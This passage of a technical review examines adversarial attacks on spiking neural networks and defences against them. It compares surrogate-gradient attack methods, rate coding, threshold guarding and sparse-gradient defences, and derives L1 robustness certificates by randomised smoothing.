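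Normalising also doesn't account for when the changes occur. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu limit flips at each time step, so an attacker allowed 10 flips per step over four steps has 40 in total. An L1 budget of 40 on the whole input would permit the same attacks, but also a sudden flash of 40 flips in a single step, which the per-step limit prevents.

Visibility is harder to put into a budget because it depends on the time windows used to view the recording. Dipu and colleagues built attacks with $D_A=0$ for one set of windows, but shifting the windows, halving their width or letting them overlap made the changes visible. When the attacker had to stay hidden from additional fixed sets of windows, the success rate against a small convolutional SNN on DVS-Gesture fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then to 37.2%.

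A nonzero L1 distance does not guarantee detection. In the same experiments, the retiming attack of Yu and colleagues changed the coarse counts but still often evaded the detector.

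## L-infinity attacks on images fed to spiking networks

The most common threat model for spiking networks comes unchanged from image classification. It is a white-box, untargeted attack that alters the photograph before encoding, under an L-infinity limit of usually 8/255. There is no separate limit on L1, the total change in pixel intensity. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

### The claim of inherent robustness

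Early results suggested that SNNs resist such attacks without any defence. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) compared three networks with the same layers: a non-spiking network, a spiking network converted from it by keeping the weights and adjusting the thresholds, and a converted network trained further with surrogate gradients. The further training cut the number of time steps from 2,500 to 100 or 200. Both spiking networks received rate-coded images.

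The attacks were FGSM and seven-step PGD, both with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The black-box tests used the same adversarial images for all three networks. These images were generated on a separately trained ordinary network. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

| Layout and dataset | Attack | Ordinary | Converted | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | white-box | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
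| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | black-box | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | white-box | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | black-box | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | white-box | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | black-box | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The further-trained network did best in five of the six rows, and Sharmin and colleagues offered two explanations. First, rate coding over few time steps is coarse, so it blurs small changes to a pixel. Second, leaky neurons fire less and pass on less of the perturbation. In black-box tests on VGG5, cutting the time steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under FGSM by about 5 points, and increasing the leak raised it by 3 to 6 points.

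Those are modest gains, and a network with 3.8% white-box accuracy is not usefully robust. The paper also contains evidence that the attacks computed on spiking networks were weaker. PGD images made using an ordinary network left the further-trained spiking network with 9.7% accuracy, while those made using another spiking network of the same kind left it with 17.0%. Images from the more similar network should transfer better, so the problem is probably the gradient computed through the spikes. The white-box attacks used that gradient too. The paper limits its conclusion to gradient-based attacks on these types of network and asks for tests with more diverse attacks.

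### An attack on firing rates

In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) built a better gradient by first testing what information the spikes carry. They randomly shuffled the order of each neuron's output spikes in trained networks, which destroys the timing but keeps the count. Accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.5% for a network with leaky neurons on CIFAR-10, and from 77.0% to 75.4% on the event recordings of CIFAR10-DVS, so nearly all the information these networks use is in the firing rates.

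The attack by Bu and colleagues therefore ignores individual spikes in the backward pass. It treats each neuron as a function from its average input current to its average firing rate, and multiplies the slopes from layer to layer. A neuron that keeps a fraction τ of its voltage at each step and receives a constant input $I$ settles at a voltage of $I/(1-\tau)$, so it never fires if $I$ is below $(1-\tau)V_{\text{th}}$. The true rate curve is flat up to that point and then rises with infinite slope. Bu and colleagues replace it with two straight lines. For τ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1, the slope is 0.2 for inputs up to 0.1, about 0.52 for inputs from 0.1 to 2, and zero beyond.

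On a CIFAR-10 network with leakless neurons and direct coding, the new gradient raised the success rate of white-box FGSM from 86.3% to 93.7%. On a deeper network with leaky neurons, it raised the black-box success rate from 67.1% to 80.1%. PGD barely improved in the white-box tests because it already succeeded on over 99% of directly coded images.

Bu and colleagues then tested the effect of the leak. They trained six spiking networks, with τ from 0.5 to 1, and an ordinary network with coarsened activations for comparison. FGSM with the usual surrogate gradient succeeded about as often on the spiking networks as on the ordinary one. With the rate gradient, it succeeded more often on every spiking network, and the supposed benefit of leaky neurons disappeared.

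Attacks on rate-coded inputs succeeded less often, at 58.0% for FGSM and 57.1% for five-step PGD. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM because it takes more steps, so its lower success rate suggests that the random encoding was disrupting the search. Simulating the network for twice as long during the attack, which averages out some of the randomness, raised the FGSM success rate to 60.5%.

### How a bad surrogate gradient hides a weakness

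Suppose the attacker uses a rectangular surrogate derivative of width $w$, equal to $1/w$ for voltages within $w/2$ of the threshold and zero elsewhere. For a neuron with a threshold of 1 and a voltage of 0.3, setting $w = 1$ makes the rectangle start at 0.5, so the derivative is zero and no path from the image through this neuron contributes to the attacker's gradient. With $w = 2$, the rectangle starts at 0 and the derivative is 0.5.

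Each layer blocks more of the paths that carry the gradient back to the image. If half of the neurons in each of four layers pass no gradient, only about one path in sixteen remains. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it leaves a pixel unchanged when no gradient reaches it, and when the sign is wrong it shifts the pixel by the full ε in a direction that lowers the loss.

PGD uses the same surrogate derivative at every step, so more steps may only repeat the error. The loss levels off, and the researcher records a high robust accuracy even though a successful perturbation exists within the budget. Widening a rectangular surrogate does not always fix this, because a very wide one gives neurons that no allowed change could flip the same weight as neurons about to fire.

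The effect is large. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* applies FGSM at 8/255 to one CIFAR-10 network with several surrogate curves. The robust accuracies below are calculated from the network's clean accuracy of 94.7% and the attack success rates.

| Curve used by the attacker | Attack success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| rectangle, width 0.5 | 27.2% | 69.0% |
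| triangle | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| rectangle, width 1 (used in training) | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| rectangle, width 2 | 64.1% | 34.0% |
| arctangent | 68.6% | 29.8% |
| potential-dependent | 79.6% | 19.4% |

Every row uses the same weights and the same budget. Even a white-box attacker who knows the training curve would overestimate the network's robustness by 26 points compared with the last row, because the curve used to adjust weights during training is not guaranteed to be the best one for adjusting pixels.

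### Fitting the curve to the network

The potential-dependent surrogate gradient in the last row takes its width from the network under attack. Lun and colleagues start from a method for estimating a slope without differentiating. The method is to shift the voltage up and down by a random amount $z\sigma$, check whether the spike changes, and average the result over many values of $z$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the voltages that the running network produces. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on the threshold, so the curve is wider when the network's voltages are more spread out.

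There is a complication. Most neurons are silent most of the time, so most voltages lie below the threshold, and a centred curve would give the silent neurons too much weight. Lun and colleagues shift the curve to the right by half a standard deviation:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \leftarrow \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-V_{\text{th}}-0.5\,\sigma)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

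For the neuron above, with a voltage of 0.3, a threshold of 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives about 0.13, whereas the narrow rectangle gave zero. The derivation assumes normally distributed voltages and is accurate only near their mean, so the half-deviation shift is a correction supported by tests rather than proof.

The paper's main result is a 100% success rate for PGD on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a spiking transformer with a clean accuracy of 84.3%. The gain is small, because PGD with the training curve already succeeded on 99.89% of the images. The success rate of FGSM rose more, from 56.3% to 79.7%. PGD with the rate gradient of Bu and colleagues succeeded on only 2.8% of the images. A researcher who used only that attack would have reported a robust accuracy of about 82% for this network, when the true figure is zero.

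The gain matters most on defended networks. Adversarial training, the standard defence, attacks images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a budget of 2/255, the new curve raised PGD's success rate at 8/255 from 28.2% to 62.2%, so robust accuracy fell from 65% to 34%.

### Longer attacks, and a curve for every neuron

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take the same idea much further. They give each neuron its own curve at each time step for each image, rather than using one width for many neurons, and update that curve as the attack proceeds.

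They measure how badly a curve $g$ fails a neuron at distance $x$ from the threshold by

$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt,$$

the share of the curve's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. A value near 1 means that the neuron is far out in the tail and its gradient has nearly vanished. A sharper curve imitates the true step better but pushes $G$ towards 1. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that $G$ is concave in the distance. By Jensen's inequality, a limit on $G$ at a neuron's average distance then also limits the average of $G$ over the whole attack. They can therefore choose a tolerance $A$ and use the sharpest curve that respects it. For an arctangent curve and $A = 0.87$, the sharpness is about 3.1 divided by the average distance. A neuron that hovers 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and one that stays 1.0 away gets 3.1. The full method adds a small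 allowance for how much the distance fluctuates.

The attack also replaces the gradient's sign in PGD with a running average of each pixel's gradient, divided by a running estimate of that gradient's size. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign is therefore changed in smaller steps. A cap on each step keeps any one pixel from overshooting.

The team trained its own CIFAR-10 networks with four existing defences instead of using the original models, then attacked them with 100 steps at 8/255. The baseline is the training curve with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

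| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, training curve and APGD | Robust, new curve and new PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 78.7% | 24.6% | 11.6% |
| the same, with limits on each layer's sensitivity | 80.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| the same, with a sparse-gradient penalty | 77.9% | 39.2% | 23.0% |
| TRADES, a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy | 81.1% | 33.7% | 20.4% |

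Robust accuracy fell by 13 to 16 points, in two cases to less than half. The paper reports attack success rates without defining them. Some exceed the clean accuracy, and all those on event recordings are whole tenths of a per cent, as expected with a test set of 1,000. Both facts suggest that the rates include every misclassified image, even those the network got wrong before the attack, so the table gives robust accuracy as 100% minus each rate. Lun and colleagues report some success rates below the network's clean error rate, so they must use a different definition, and the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

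The most striking result is for a network of "parallel" spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step. The baseline attack reduced its accuracy to 21.5%, an earlier attack that combines rate and timing gradients reduced it to 55.3%, and the new method reduced it to 1.4%.

Longer attacks also reversed earlier rankings. On the network with plain adversarial training, APGD succeeded more often with the ordinary training curve (75.4%) than with the potential-dependent curve (69.3%) or the rate gradient (63.9%). The papers that introduced those two gradients had run PGD for ten steps or fewer. A gradient that raises the loss quickly at first may stall later, so it can rank higher in a short test than in a long one.

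Even 100 steps may be too few. In the supplement to *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, the loss levels off only at around 1,000 steps, so the lower robust accuracies in the table are still upper limits. Running time is not a major obstacle. On one graphics processor, 100 steps on 256 images took 15.4 seconds, compared with 11.3 seconds for the training curve.

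### Keeping neurons away from the threshold

If neurons near the threshold make a network easier to attack, a defence can try to keep neurons' voltages away from it. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes two arguments for doing so. One concerns the network itself, where noise is more likely to change the output of a neuron near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 and random noise with standard deviation 0.1 disturbs the voltage, a neuron at 0.95 has a 31% chance of changing its output, while one at 0.6 has a chance of about 0.003%.

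The other argument bounds the damage from an attack by ε² times the squared size of the network's input gradient. The surrogate gradient peaks at the firing threshold, so having fewer neurons near the threshold makes the input gradient smaller. This supports the defence less than it seems to, because the deployed network has no surrogate gradient, and shrinking one may only make it less useful to the attacker without making the network more robust.

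The threshold guarding defence penalises any voltage within a set margin of the firing threshold and adds random noise to the neurons. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the number of PGD steps increases.

| Training method | Clean | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ordinary, with threshold guarding | 88.8% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
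| adversarial, with sensitivity limits | 91.4% | 23.9% | 19.8% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| adversarial, with sensitivity limits and threshold guarding | 87.3% | 54.6% | 47.7% | 38.1% | 33.1% |

The accuracy in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the attack had not converged. Accuracy was still falling, by 5 points between 20 and 40 steps. Without adversarial training, it is close to zero at 40 steps.

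Attacks on networks with noisy neurons need another precaution, because each run gives a different gradient. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over several runs. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhang and colleagues averaged over three runs per step, which is a small sample. Under seven steps of APGD, their adversarially trained network kept 18.9% accuracy, compared with 14.5% for a competing network with a sparse-gradient penalty. At 40 steps the lead nearly disappeared, with accuracies of 7.5% and 7.2%.

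Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested threshold guarding in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*. They tried attacks using several surrogate curves and the rate gradient, and reported the result of the strongest one. Without adversarial training, a threshold-guarded CIFAR-10 network kept 0.18% accuracy after ten steps of PGD, whereas the original paper reported 6.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because they used eight time steps instead of four and describe only the voltage penalty, so their version may lack the noise. Still, the result gives little reason to think that threshold guarding works on its own.

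### Sparse gradients and what they cost

Related defences try to make most entries of the input gradient zero, because in theory an attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of non-zero entries. A zero entry makes the network robust only if the pixel has no influence on the output. An entry can also be zero because the surrogate curve blocks the gradient from reaching a pixel that does have influence.

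Under the strong attack of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, adding the sparse-gradient penalty to adversarial training still raised robust accuracy from 11.6% to 23.0%, while lowering clean accuracy by less than a point. This is the best evidence for the penalty, which is much less dependable without adversarial training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the penalty alone left one CIFAR-10 network with 11.7% accuracy after ten PGD steps and another with 0.9%. The loss of clean accuracy also varies. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that adding the penalty to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 68.6% to 62.8% and raised accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 6.7% to 9.8%.

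Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report that some networks have sparse gradients without any penalty. They trained undefended residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with seven steps of PGD. The deepest network had a clean accuracy of only 73.3% and kept 40.6% under attack. They traced part of the sparsity to max pooling, which passes on the largest value in a small block and sends the gradient back only to that position. When they used average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole block, clean accuracy rose to 75.3% and accuracy under attack fell to 33.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised clean accuracy from 38.9% to 43.4% and reduced accuracy under attack from 16.0% to 13.4%.

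The trade-off is consistent across their networks, but it may be between accuracy and the quality of the attack. If the values entering the pool are spikes, all the values in a block with no spikes tie for the largest. A new spike at any position would change the output, but the software typically sends the gradient to only one position, so the attacker misses most of the useful changes.

Luu and Luu acknowledge that misleading gradients may have influenced their results. They checked that the gradients kept a stable size, but this does not establish that the gradients point in the right direction. An undefended network's 40% robust accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the 11.6% that a related, adversarially trained network kept under the stronger attack, although the two used different encodings. An attack with seven steps and a single surrogate curve can't determine whether misleading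 gradients inflated the 40% figure.

### Random rounding of the image

Liu and colleagues put their own defence in the encoder, which randomly rounds each pixel at each time step to one of the two nearest multiples of $1/N$, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original value. For $N = 2$, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. With $N = 1$ the method is ordinary rate coding, and as $N$ grows it approaches direct coding. The variance at each step is at most $1/(4N^2)$, so raising $N$ lowers the limit on the noise.

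| Encoding | Clean accuracy | After 50 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| random rounding, N = 2 | 87.4% | 6.4% |
| rate coding | 81.7% | 14.7% |

Random rounding, combined with adversarial training and sensitivity limits on a wider network, raised accuracy after 50 attack steps from 13.1% to 26.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 88.9%.

Liu and colleagues avoided the mistake that invalidated earlier claims by trying several gradients and keeping the strongest result. They do not mention averaging over the encoder's random draws, but their results suggest that it matters. With direct coding, that wider network kept 19.3% accuracy after ten steps of APGD and 20.5% after ten steps of PGD. With random rounding, it kept 48.4% after APGD and 33.7% after PGD. APGD shortens its steps when the loss stops improving, so a loss that jumps with every new draw can easily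 make it shorten them at the wrong time.

The encoder also preserves the perturbation on average, so brightening a pixel by 8/255 raises its mean encoded value by 8/255, as under direct coding. The defence hides that shift in noise, but an attacker can recover much of it by averaging over enough draws.

Some benefit may remain after such averaging. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained, rate-coded network with 50 steps and ten draws per step. Under their strongest attack, it kept 36.4% accuracy, compared with 11.6% for the directly coded network, but its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. The attack on the directly coded network used twice as many steps, which may explain part of the gap. Mukhoty and colleagues (2024) also compare the two encodings and give a proof for the rate-coded one.

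### The same budget on event frames

Several of these papers apply the image budget to CIFAR10-DVS recordings represented as integer grids. Lun and colleagues allow a change of 8/255 in each cell, and PGD succeeds on up to 46% of the recordings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network, which kept 63.9% accuracy when the attack used the surrogate gradient curve from training and 50.9% when it used their own method. The warning about surrogate gradients therefore applies to event data too, since the attacker has to differentiate through the same kind of neuron.

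We can infer little about a real sensor from the robust accuracy, because the limit on the change to each cell is far below one event. On the grids of 327,680 cells that Lun and colleagues use, the attacker can make changes with a total L1 size of about 10,280 events without adding or removing a single whole event. A network might withstand this attack and still fail when someone inserts fifty real events. It could also fail under this attack but be safe from any attacker limited to whole events.

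Nor does an attack on directly coded photographs test timing, which someone who can write to an event stream controls for every event.

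## A certified L1 radius for rate-coded images

Attacking a network gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction. Mukhoty and colleagues gave the first such proof for SNNs under an L1 budget in 2024. The L1 size of a perturbation is the total absolute change in pixel intensities, each scaled from 0 to 1, before the encoder turns the image into spikes.

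### Randomised smoothing

The proof relies on randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into one with a provable radius. Take a base classifier $f$ that returns a probability for each class. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise $\eta$ to the input, runs $f$, and averages the output over all possible noise:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,[f(x+\eta)].$$

The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest average score under $f$ across noisy copies of the input. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of these copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and the averages barely change, even where $f$ itself changes abruptly. The prediction therefore stays the same if the top class leads by a large enough margin.

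For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction is safe within an L2 radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big),$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two highest class averages and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_a=0.9$ and $p_b=0.1$, the radius is about 0.32. Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a deep network, so the software runs $f$ on many noisy copies and counts the predictions. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

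### Rate coding as smoothing

A rate-coded network already has noise in its encoder. The spike $z_i$ of a pixel at one time step is a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 with probability $x_i$. Averaging over these draws gives

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{Ber}(x)}\,[f(z)],$$

where $f$ is the network that receives the spikes. An ordinary run of the network is one sample from this average. Direct coding involves no draws, so it corresponds to the unsmoothed $f$. Mukhoty and colleagues use this difference to explain why rate-coded networks withstand attacks better.

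The type of noise determines which norm suits the certificate. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel has no preferred direction, so only the perturbation's $L_2$ norm matters. The $L_1$ norm suits Bernoulli noise because $\|\delta\|_1$ is the expected number of spikes that change per time step when the clean and perturbed images share their random numbers. The probability that any spike changes in a time step is therefore at most $\|\delta\|_1$.

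*RSC-SNN* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also connects rate coding with smoothing, but by comparing means and variances, and treats rate coding and Gaussian smoothing as equivalent in theory. A pixel with value $x$ has mean $x$ under both methods, but its variance is $x(1-x)$ under rate coding and a constant $\sigma^2$ under Gaussian noise. A black pixel therefore gets no noise under rate coding, so the Gaussian radius does not carry over. The L1 argument still works for black pixels, because brightening one by 0.01 produces a spike in only one of every hundred draws on average.

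### The theorem for one time step

Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the two highest entries of $g(x)$. For $T=1$, the smoothed prediction is the same for every valid image $x+\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a-p_b}{2}.$$

To prove this, hold every pixel except $i$ fixed and separate the cases in which that pixel does and does not spike. The average for class $y$ is

$$g_y(x) = x_i\,\mathbb{E}[f_y(z)\mid z_i=1] + (1-x_i)\,\mathbb{E}[f_y(z)\mid z_i=0].$$

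This is a straight line in $x_i$, with slope

$$\frac{\partial g_y}{\partial x_i} = \mathbb{E}[f_y(z)\mid z_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[f_y(z)\mid z_i=0].$$

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the slope lies between −1 and 1. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ therefore changes $g_y$ by at most $\sum_i|\delta_i| = \|\delta\|_1$. The leading class's score can fall by at most this amount and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $2\|\delta\|_1$. The leading class stays ahead if the original gap was larger than $2\|\delta\|_1$.

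With $p_a=0.8$ and $p_b=0.1$, the radius is 0.35, equivalent to a change of 89 grey levels to a single pixel value. The proof doesn't rely on gradients through the network or any property of its neurons, so a badly chosen surrogate curve can't invalidate it.

### The published bound for several steps

One random spike per pixel gives the network little information, so the paper's networks use at least four time steps. Each pixel then produces $T$ independent spikes, and Mukhoty and colleagues prove that the slope is at most $T\,3^{T-1}$. The certified condition becomes

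$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a-p_b}{2\,T\,3^{T-1}}.$$

The constant $T\,3^{T-1}$ is 108 for four time steps and 17,496 for eight. Even if the network always predicted with full confidence, the radius at $T=4$ would be 0.5/108, or 1.2 grey levels on a single value.

The power of three comes from the algebra of the proof, which groups the possible spike trains of one pixel by their number of spikes. For $T=2$, the average output as a function of that pixel's intensity is

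$$h(x) = c_0(1-x)^2 + c_1x(1-x) + c_2x^2,$$

with $c_0$ and $c_2$ between 0 and 1 and $c_1$ between 0 and 2. Expanding and differentiating gives

$$h'(x) = c_1 - 2c_0 + 2x(c_0-c_1+c_2).$$

The proof bounds the derivative by dropping the negative terms and setting each remaining coefficient to its maximum. This gives $2+4x$, which reaches 6 for a white pixel. But the negative terms cancel most of the positive ones, and the derivative never exceeds 2. The paper acknowledges that a tighter bound may be possible.

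### A bound that grows only in proportion to T

The derivation that follows is not in the paper. Give every spike its own probability $p_{i,t}$, for pixel $i$ at step $t$, and let $G_y(p)$ be the average output for class $y$. Each spike is now a separate Bernoulli variable, so the one-step argument limits each derivative $\partial G_y/\partial p_{i,t}$ to between −1 and 1. Rate coding sets all $T$ probabilities of a pixel to $x_i$, and the chain rule gives

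$$\left|\frac{\partial g_y}{\partial x_i}\right| = \left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial G_y}{\partial p_{i,t}}\right| \le T.$$

The prediction is therefore safe whenever

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p_a-p_b}{2T}.$$

This radius is $3^{T-1}$ times the published one, a 27-fold gain at $T=4$ and a 2,187-fold gain at $T=8$.

No constant below $T$ holds for every network. For example, a single spiking neuron whose input weight exceeds its threshold can serve as a detector that outputs "lit" if one particular pixel spikes at least once in $T$ steps. The probability of "lit" is $1-(1-x)^T$. Its slope is $T(1-x)^{T-1}$, which equals $T$ when the pixel is black.

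The slope falls as the pixel brightens, so there is room for a slightly larger radius. With shared random numbers, the clean and perturbed encodings are identical with probability $\prod_i(1-|\delta_i|)^T$, which is at least $(1-\|\delta\|_1)^T$ for budgets up to 1. The prediction can't change if

$$\|\delta\|_1 < 1-\left(1-\frac{p_a-p_b}{2}\right)^{1/T}.$$

For four steps and a network that gives its answer with probability 1, this gives a radius of 0.159 instead of 0.125. The detector above changes its majority answer at exactly that intensity, so certifying any larger radius would require more information about the network. The comparisons below use the simpler bound.

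A factor of $T$ also appears in *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025), which studies how often random input flips change the output of very wide networks. The factor comes from adding up error probabilities over time steps, and the paper notes that it may partly reflect the method of proof. The analysis of random flips gives no radius against an attacker.

### Certified accuracy

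To certify an image, Mukhoty and colleagues first encode it ten times and choose the most frequent prediction. They then encode it another 100 times and use the count for that class to calculate a lower limit on $p_a$ at 99% confidence. Since $p_b$ can't exceed $1-p_a$, half the gap between $p_a$ and $p_b$ is at least $p_a-0.5$. If the lower limit is below 0.5, the procedure abstains. An image counts towards certified accuracy at a given radius if its predicted class is correct and its certified radius is at least that large.

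The tests cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All the networks in the table had ordinary training and use four time steps. The table's second and third columns convert the L1 radius to grey levels on a single value, the second using the published constant of 108 and the third using the constant of 4.

| Lower limit on $p_a$ | Published radius | Radius with constant 4 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | SVHN |
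|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 6.4 | 72.48% | 41.80% | 51.38% | 81.67% |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 12.8 | 67.62% | 37.62% | 46.70% | 76.85% |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 19.1 | 60.29% | 32.02% | 41.04% | 69.15% |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 25.5 | 49.71% | 25.36% | 33.54% | 56.67% |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 28.7 | 37.01% | 18.49% | 24.52% | 41.18% |

On CIFAR-10, the published certified accuracy is 72.48% at a radius of 0.1/108 and 37.01% at 0.45/108. Only the radius in the last row allows any change to an 8-bit image, because the others are smaller than one grey level. With the tighter bound, every row allows some change, and the network does not have to be run again. The same 37.01% of images are safe against any change totalling up to 28 grey levels, and the same 72.48% are safe against any totalling up to 6.

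The sharp drop in the last row is partly due to the sample size. Even if all 100 runs agree, the usual exact binomial lower bound on $p_a$ is only 0.955. With 99 matching runs, it falls to about 0.936, too low for a radius of 0.45/108. The last row therefore counts only images that the network classified correctly in all 100 runs, and more runs per image could raise the percentage. Adversarial training made little difference, giving 73.23% in the first row and 38.78% in the last for CIFAR-10.

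Mukhoty and colleagues also ran PGD with an L1 budget, using Croce and Hein's projection, and found that accuracy under attack was well above certified accuracy. Their comparison extends to four grey levels, but with 100 runs the published bound can't certify anything beyond 1.07, so much of the gap comes from the bound's constant. With a constant of 4, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be at least 72.48% over the whole range.

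### Direct and rate coding under an L-infinity attack

Most of the paper's experiments use the standard L-infinity limit of 8/255, for which the paper has no certificate. The attacks are FGSM and seven-step PGD. To get a gradient through the random encoder, the attacker uses the straight-through estimator, which treats the encoder's output as equal to its input. This is correct on average, because the mean of a spike with probability $x$ is $x$.

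The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $T=4$ under the strongest attack tested. The rate-coding results combine ten runs per image.

| Encoding and training | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| direct, ordinary | 92.15% | 0.10% |
| rate, ordinary | 83.22% | 37.74% |
| direct, adversarial | 79.15% | 41.65% |
| direct, adversarial with sensitivity limits | 83.33% | 44.44% |
| rate, adversarial | 80.54% | 53.08% |

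With ordinary training, rate coding lowers clean accuracy by 9 points and raises accuracy under attack by nearly 38. On ImageNet-100, clean accuracy similarly falls from 72.02% to 64.18%, while accuracy under attack rises from 0.02% to 19.86%. Averaging ten runs instead of one improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points but accuracy under attack by only 0.4. It also requires ten times as many network runs, which increases energy use in a system chosen to save power.

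An attacker has to account for the encoder. PGD computed for direct coding left the ordinary rate-coded network with 80.60% accuracy. The choice of gradient matters less once the attacker includes the encoder. Accuracy was then 40.97% with the rate gradient of Bu and colleagues and 37.74% with the usual surrogate gradient.

Averaging over the random draws makes the attack stronger. In their later paper on signed rate encoding, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu computed PGD through the average of ten runs. An ordinary rate-coded network kept 33.27% accuracy and an adversarially trained one kept 43.72%. The adversarially trained network scored slightly below the 44.44% for direct coding with sensitivity limits, so rate coding's clear lead after adversarial training may have come from a weak attack. However, the networks were trained separately, and the directly coded one might also do worse under a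 longer attack.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with Gaussian noise. On a small CIFAR-10 network with a noise level of 0.1, averaging the gradient over noise lowered accuracy under PGD from 37.28% to 28.72%. Even under these attacks, networks with rate coding or Gaussian noise remain more accurate than an undefended directly coded network, whose accuracy is near zero.

### The effect of more time steps

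More time steps represent the image more faithfully, but they also average out the noise. When Mukhoty and colleagues doubled $T$ from 4 to 8, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy rose from 79.55% to 83.77% in a single run, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 37.37% to 32.48%. However, a CIFAR-100 network trained on FGSM images improved from 28.56% to 33.41% under PGD.

Going from four to eight steps shrinks the published bound 162-fold but only halves the tighter bound, so the published bound exaggerates the loss. The network may also regain some of this loss if the clearer input raises $p_a$. The full factor of $T$ applies only to very dark or very bright pixels. At an intensity of 0.5 and $T=4$, the steepest possible response has a slope of 1.5, from a detector that needs at least three spikes out of four. For mid-grey pixels, this maximum slope grows roughly with the square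 root of $T$.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks with Stochastic Gating Mechanisms*, also derive a linear dependence on $T$, but by a different method. They place a random gate in front of each neuron's input and prove a limit on the expected change in loss that is proportional to $T$ and to the probability that the gates open. They interpret rate coding as a constant stream of spikes passing through gates that open with probability $x$. The analogy is imperfect because their theorem holds the gate probabilities fixed, while an attacker who edits the image changes them.

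Smoothing also can't compensate for a base network that handles noise badly. Mukhoty and colleagues converted an ordinary network into a spiking one and fed it rate-coded images. Its clean accuracy was only 11.83% at four steps and still only 63.11% at 128, compared with over 95% for direct coding. The theorem still applies to such a network, but the predictions it guarantees won't change are mostly wrong.

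### Limits of the L1 certificate

This type of certificate can't give a radius above 0.5, because the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. A better proof can't remove this limit for arbitrary networks, because at $T=1$ a classifier that outputs whether one pixel spiked changes its majority answer at an intensity of 0.5.

A standard L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 can have an L1 size of 96.4, nearly 200 times the ceiling of 0.5. An L1 change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values alters each by only 0.04 grey levels. The theorem supports the idea that encoding noise protects a network, but its radius is too small to explain the 37.74% accuracy at 8/255. That accuracy depends on how the trained network responds to noise and on how well the attacker searches.

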